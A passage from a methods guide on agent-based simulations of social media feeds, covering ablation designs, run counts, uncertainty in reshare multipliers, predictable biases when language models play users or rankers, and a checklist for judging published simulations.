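| No ranking or diffusion | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ranking | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
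| Diffusion | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Ranking and diffusion | 11.1 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Recommendation appears to have a negligible effect on the spread in the top row, but it doubles the spread in the bottom row. Moderation prevents a third of a share at the top left and more than seven shares at the bottom left.

Each part of the model needs its own definition of "off". Turning ranking off can mean showing the newest posts first, and turning recommendation off can mean showing only posts from followed accounts, with the feed kept at the same length so that the number of exposures doesn't change.

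Each combination also needs repeated runs, because chance affects every run. If the outcome has a standard deviation of s between runs and each combination gets n runs, the standard errors are:

effect of one part, averaged over the other three = s / (2√n)

extra effect of combining two parts = s / √n

In the LLM-agent study of recommended posts and accounts, the variance of opinion differed by about 0.15 between runs, and recommendation raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. With s at 0.15, ten runs per combination give standard errors of 0.024 for single effects and 0.047 for combined ones, which is enough to detect most single effects of this size but not most combined ones. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition. Doing the same here would reduce the errors to 0.014 and 0.027 and take 16 × 30 = 480 runs. Starting every combination from the same networks and opinions reduces the noise further.

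This many runs can be expensive. Shirani and Bayati made about 120,000 calls to a language model per run, so 480 runs of that size would take about 58 million. A cheaper plan starts with ten combinations: everything off, everything on, each part alone, and everything except each part. If each part has about the same effect alone as it does in the full model, the other six combinations are unlikely to produce unexpected results.

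### Varying the uncertain numbers

The ablation example treats the multipliers as known, but a modeller usually has only a range for each. Suppose that R without platform effects is between 0.4 and 0.6, the multiplier for ranking is between 1.2 and 1.6, and the multiplier for diffusion is between 1.1 and 1.4. At the low ends, R is 0.53 and the mean cascade is 2.1. At the high ends, R is 1.34 and the formula no longer gives a finite mean, so the range is too wide to be useful as a forecast.

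Measurements of real cascades can narrow the range. If they average between 10 and 12.5 shares, R must be between 0.90 and 0.92, and the modeller can discard every combination of values that puts R outside those limits. Switching ranking off divides R by between 1.2 and 1.6, which lowers the mean cascade to between 2.3 and 4.3 shares. The modeller can then report that ranking accounts for a large part of the sharing, and that switching it off would cut the mean cascade by 60% to 81%.

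The same procedure works for choices that aren't numbers, such as the update rule, the personas and the language model. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the design, such as a different network, from changes that only reword the same information. A result that depends on rewording is hard to defend, because there is usually no evidence for preferring one wording to another.

### Errors with a predictable direction

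A modeller can easily count ranking twice by accident. Suppose each share reaches 40 people. If the platform chose them at random, 1% would reshare, but the ranker chooses people who are more likely to reshare, so 1.5% do. R is then 0.6 and the mean cascade size is 2.5. If a modeller measures the 1.5% on the real platform, treats it as the average user's reshare rate and adds a ranker with the same effect, the simulated rate rises to 2.25%. This gives an R of 0.9 and a mean cascade size of 10. With the simulated ranker off, the mean is 2.5, but the true figure without ranking is 1.7. The simulation therefore overstates both the spread and the effect of ranking. As with the fitting problem described earlier, the modeller can avoid this by measuring reshare rates on an unranked feed or fitting them with the simulated ranker running.

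A prompt can cause a similar problem. In Shirani and Bayati's simulation, the prompt instructs agents to engage more with posts near the top of the feed and with posts by people they follow. The ranker also puts posts by followed people near the top, so both instructions increase engagement with these posts. This does little harm when comparing two messages under the same feed, but it would distort an ablation of ranking.

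Using one language model as both user and ranker makes the ranker unrealistically accurate. Suppose a user would like 10 of 100 eligible posts, and the feed shows 10. A random feed would include one of the liked posts on average, and a realistic ranker might include three. A language model predicting its own later answers could include nine or ten. The simulation would then greatly exaggerate how well the platform can match users' tastes, and any odd preference of the model would affect both what the feed shows and how users react. Adding random errors to the ranker's scores until it is about as accurate as a real one would reduce the problem.

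| Error | Usual effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|
| Adding ranking to reshare rates from a ranked feed | Spread and the effect of ranking too large |
| One language model as user and ranker | Effect of ranking too large |
| Giving agents the whole feed as one text in ranked order | Effect of ranking probably too large |
| Personas with strong partisan sentences | Segregation too high, effect of the feed probably too small |
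| Judging the model only by total views | Could be wrong in either direction |

### A checklist for readers

These questions can help a reader judge a published simulation:

- Is the claim about a possible mechanism, a forecast or a change to the platform?
- What is the baseline feed, and does every version of the model give users the same number of exposures?
- Did the modellers compare who saw what with data from a real platform, or only total views?
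- Did they reproduce an experiment that they had not used for calibration, and did they match the size of its effect as well as the direction?
- Would a much simpler model, such as users who click at random, have passed the same test?
- Did they switch parts off in combination, with enough runs to tell the effects from chance?
- If language models play the users, are the full prompts public, and does the result survive a different wording and a different model?
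- Do they report a range of results, and does their conclusion hold across all of it?
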